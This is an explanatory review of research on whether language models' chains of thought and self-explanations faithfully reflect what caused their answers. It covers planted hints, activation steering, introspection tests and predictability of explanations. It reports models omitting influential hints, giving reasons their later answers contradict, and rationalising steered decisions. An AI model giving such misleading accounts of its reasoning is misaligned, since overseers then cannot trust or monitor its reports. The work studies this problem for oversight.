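A language model's own account of its reasoning can help people predict its behaviour, but it is not a reliable record of what caused an answer. In recent experiments, models often left out influences that had changed their answers, and some gave reasons that their next answers contradicted. On hard problems, though, models seem to do part of the computation in the text they write.

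### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

Many current models generate a chain of thought, a step-by-step text, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because it is part of the model's input when it generates the answer. A user can also ask a model to explain an answer it has already given. That explanation cannot have influenced the answer, though it may still describe the answer's cause correctly.

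A language model's account of its own reasoning is not a proof about the network. If a model writes that it predicted heart disease because of a patient's age, that statement guarantees nothing about its predictions for other patients, and age may not have affected the prediction at all.

Even so, a model's own accounts of its reasoning are the explanations most users see. They take only the time needed to generate some extra text, and users can get them without access to the model's weights. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that they are easy to read and that users can ask follow-up questions.

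The user may not see everything the model wrote. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the internal computation, the raw chain of thought, the summary that some companies show instead, and the final explanation. A summary may omit doubts and reversals in the raw text, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Most of the tests below used raw text from open models, so their results may not hold for summaries.

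### Hints planted in the prompt

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered once without a hint and once with each of several hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to that option after a hint in the text.

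Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint. A second check searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other language models. The table shows how often each check found that the model had acknowledged the hint:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
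| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With Claude as the judge, the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But the choice of judge can matter almost as much as the choice of model, as the professor hint shows. The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test but only 39% in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, whose hints were less explicit. These percentages are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for measuring how honest a model is.

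A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so Young goes too far in suggesting that models systematically suppress acknowledgment of the hint. Still, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a model's written reasoning can leave out a hint and still describe the rest correctly. They had three small models answer the same questions many times. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor hint was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the two Llama models. With hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts hardly raised this chance.

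Their distinction between incomplete and false explanations is sound, but the 90% figure offers limited reassurance because a user normally reads only one attempt. If each attempt independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. An incomplete explanation can also mislead as badly as a false one if it omits the influence that decided the answer.

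### When the reasoning has to pass through the text

The design of a transformer gives some reason to trust long chains of thought. While a model computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first layers only through a token the model writes. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out therefore has to pass through the text. The model can do a short calculation within its layers, so the steps it writes for one may be unnecessary.

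In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut off the chain of thought at different points and made the model answer immediately. They also trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations. On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, both methods often found the final answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

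*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not reproduce the early answers on MMLU with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. This doesn't contradict the original result, because Boppana and colleagues also found that the answer becomes readable later in smaller models.

Another way to test whether the written reasoning matters is to edit it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models, including QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning, on 600 maths problems that all of them could solve. The edits inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters or paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the model then wrote eight continuations of each edited text. For most problems, most continuations still reached the right answer, though early edits did more harm than late ones.

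An unchanged answer after one edit is weak evidence that the reasoning text is irrelevant. The models often wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" after the damaged text, and some edits more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Paraphrasing the text removed many expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy, even though the meaning stayed the same. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) adds that chains of thought are redundant, so a model can often recover a damaged step from the others.

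Text that affects the answer can still give the wrong reason for it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models decide whether to call an outside tool. They could predict the decision from the activations, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. They then changed the activations, which reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The chain of thought often justified the new decision with other reasons, even though the researchers' change had caused it.

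### Reports about internal states

A model's explanation of its reasoning would be more trustworthy if the model could observe its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Claude models by injecting the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asking whether the model detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported it before the injection had affected anything they wrote, so they could not have inferred it from their own text. Lindsey warns that the models may have made up the other details in their reports.

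*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same ability in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, with no false alarms for several versions of the prompt. It also found that training can hide the ability. Removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9%, mainly by adding a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible. So a model that denies noticing anything may also be misreporting its state.

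The models may detect only that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could also choose "the prompt was manipulated", neither could reliably tell these trials from the ones with an injection.

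A model can appear to introspect without access to its internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which models reported their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose tokens. They generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. Another model could guess the temperature from the text just as well.

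Even perfect detection of injected concepts would not be enough to explain a model's decision. To explain why it recommended surgery, a model would have to report which of its many internal states affected the recommendation and how, and none of these experiments tests whether it can do that.

### Whether explanations predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues avoid the question of introspection and ask whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. If a model attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, for example, its diagnosis for a similar but younger patient may well differ. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is

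(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations improved accuracy.

Models had only a small advantage in explaining their own answers. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other families. About 90% of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could supply without access to the first model's internal states, and the remainder is some evidence of self-knowledge.

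Methods that test the model directly may give better explanations. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found that separate explanation methods were consistently more faithful than the models' own explanations when the task was to decide whether two database records describe the same thing.

Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men. Randomness in a model's answers may explain some contradictions, but Mayne and colleagues estimate that it accounts for only a minority of the failures. The explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where they scored 6% on average, compared with 42.8% for diabetes.

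### Checking explanations against an exact answer

Someone still has to judge whether an explanation is right, and language models can be poor judges. Li and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a piece of code, another model's analysis of its security flaws, and the correct answer. For analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, their combined verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Li and colleagues also found some evidence inside the model that part of its reasoning influenced its answers, but that doesn't make the reasoning easier to judge.

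For a small enough task, an exact method can check a language model's explanations. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests language models that explain another system's decisions, such as why a robot moved left. Its seven tasks include crossing a slippery frozen lake, solving the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, and controlling the water level of a dam. Each task has a finite number of states and known probabilities for the outcomes of each action. A model checker, a program that examines every reachable state, can therefore compute the highest possible chance of success from any state and after any action.

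Suppose an explanation states that the robot went left because going right leads to a dead end. If the model checker finds that the chance of success after going right is zero, the claim is true. If the chance is 0.3, the claim is false. Gross and Spieker turned claims like this into ten kinds of question, such as which action is best or whether success has become impossible, and mostly chose difficult cases:

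| Explainer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% |
| Random guessing | 51% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% |

The scores behind these averages vary widely between tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle but only 59% on scheduling jobs in a workshop, where guessing scored 53%. The puzzle is famous, so the model may have learned its solution in training. In three of the seven tasks, every score for comparing two states is exactly 0 or 1, even for random guessing. This suggests that each of these scores is based on very few cases, which makes the averages less precise than they look.

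The test covers only part of what an explanation needs. The models answered set questions in a fixed format rather than writing free explanations. An explainer that fails can't be trusted to explain decisions in that task, but one that passes may still cite a true fact that had nothing to do with the decision. Gross and Spieker also note that the test doesn't show whether a language model's words match its own computation. Checking that in the same way would require a complete list of the language model's internal states and how each leads to the next, small enough for a model checker to process. Nobody has such a list for a large model.
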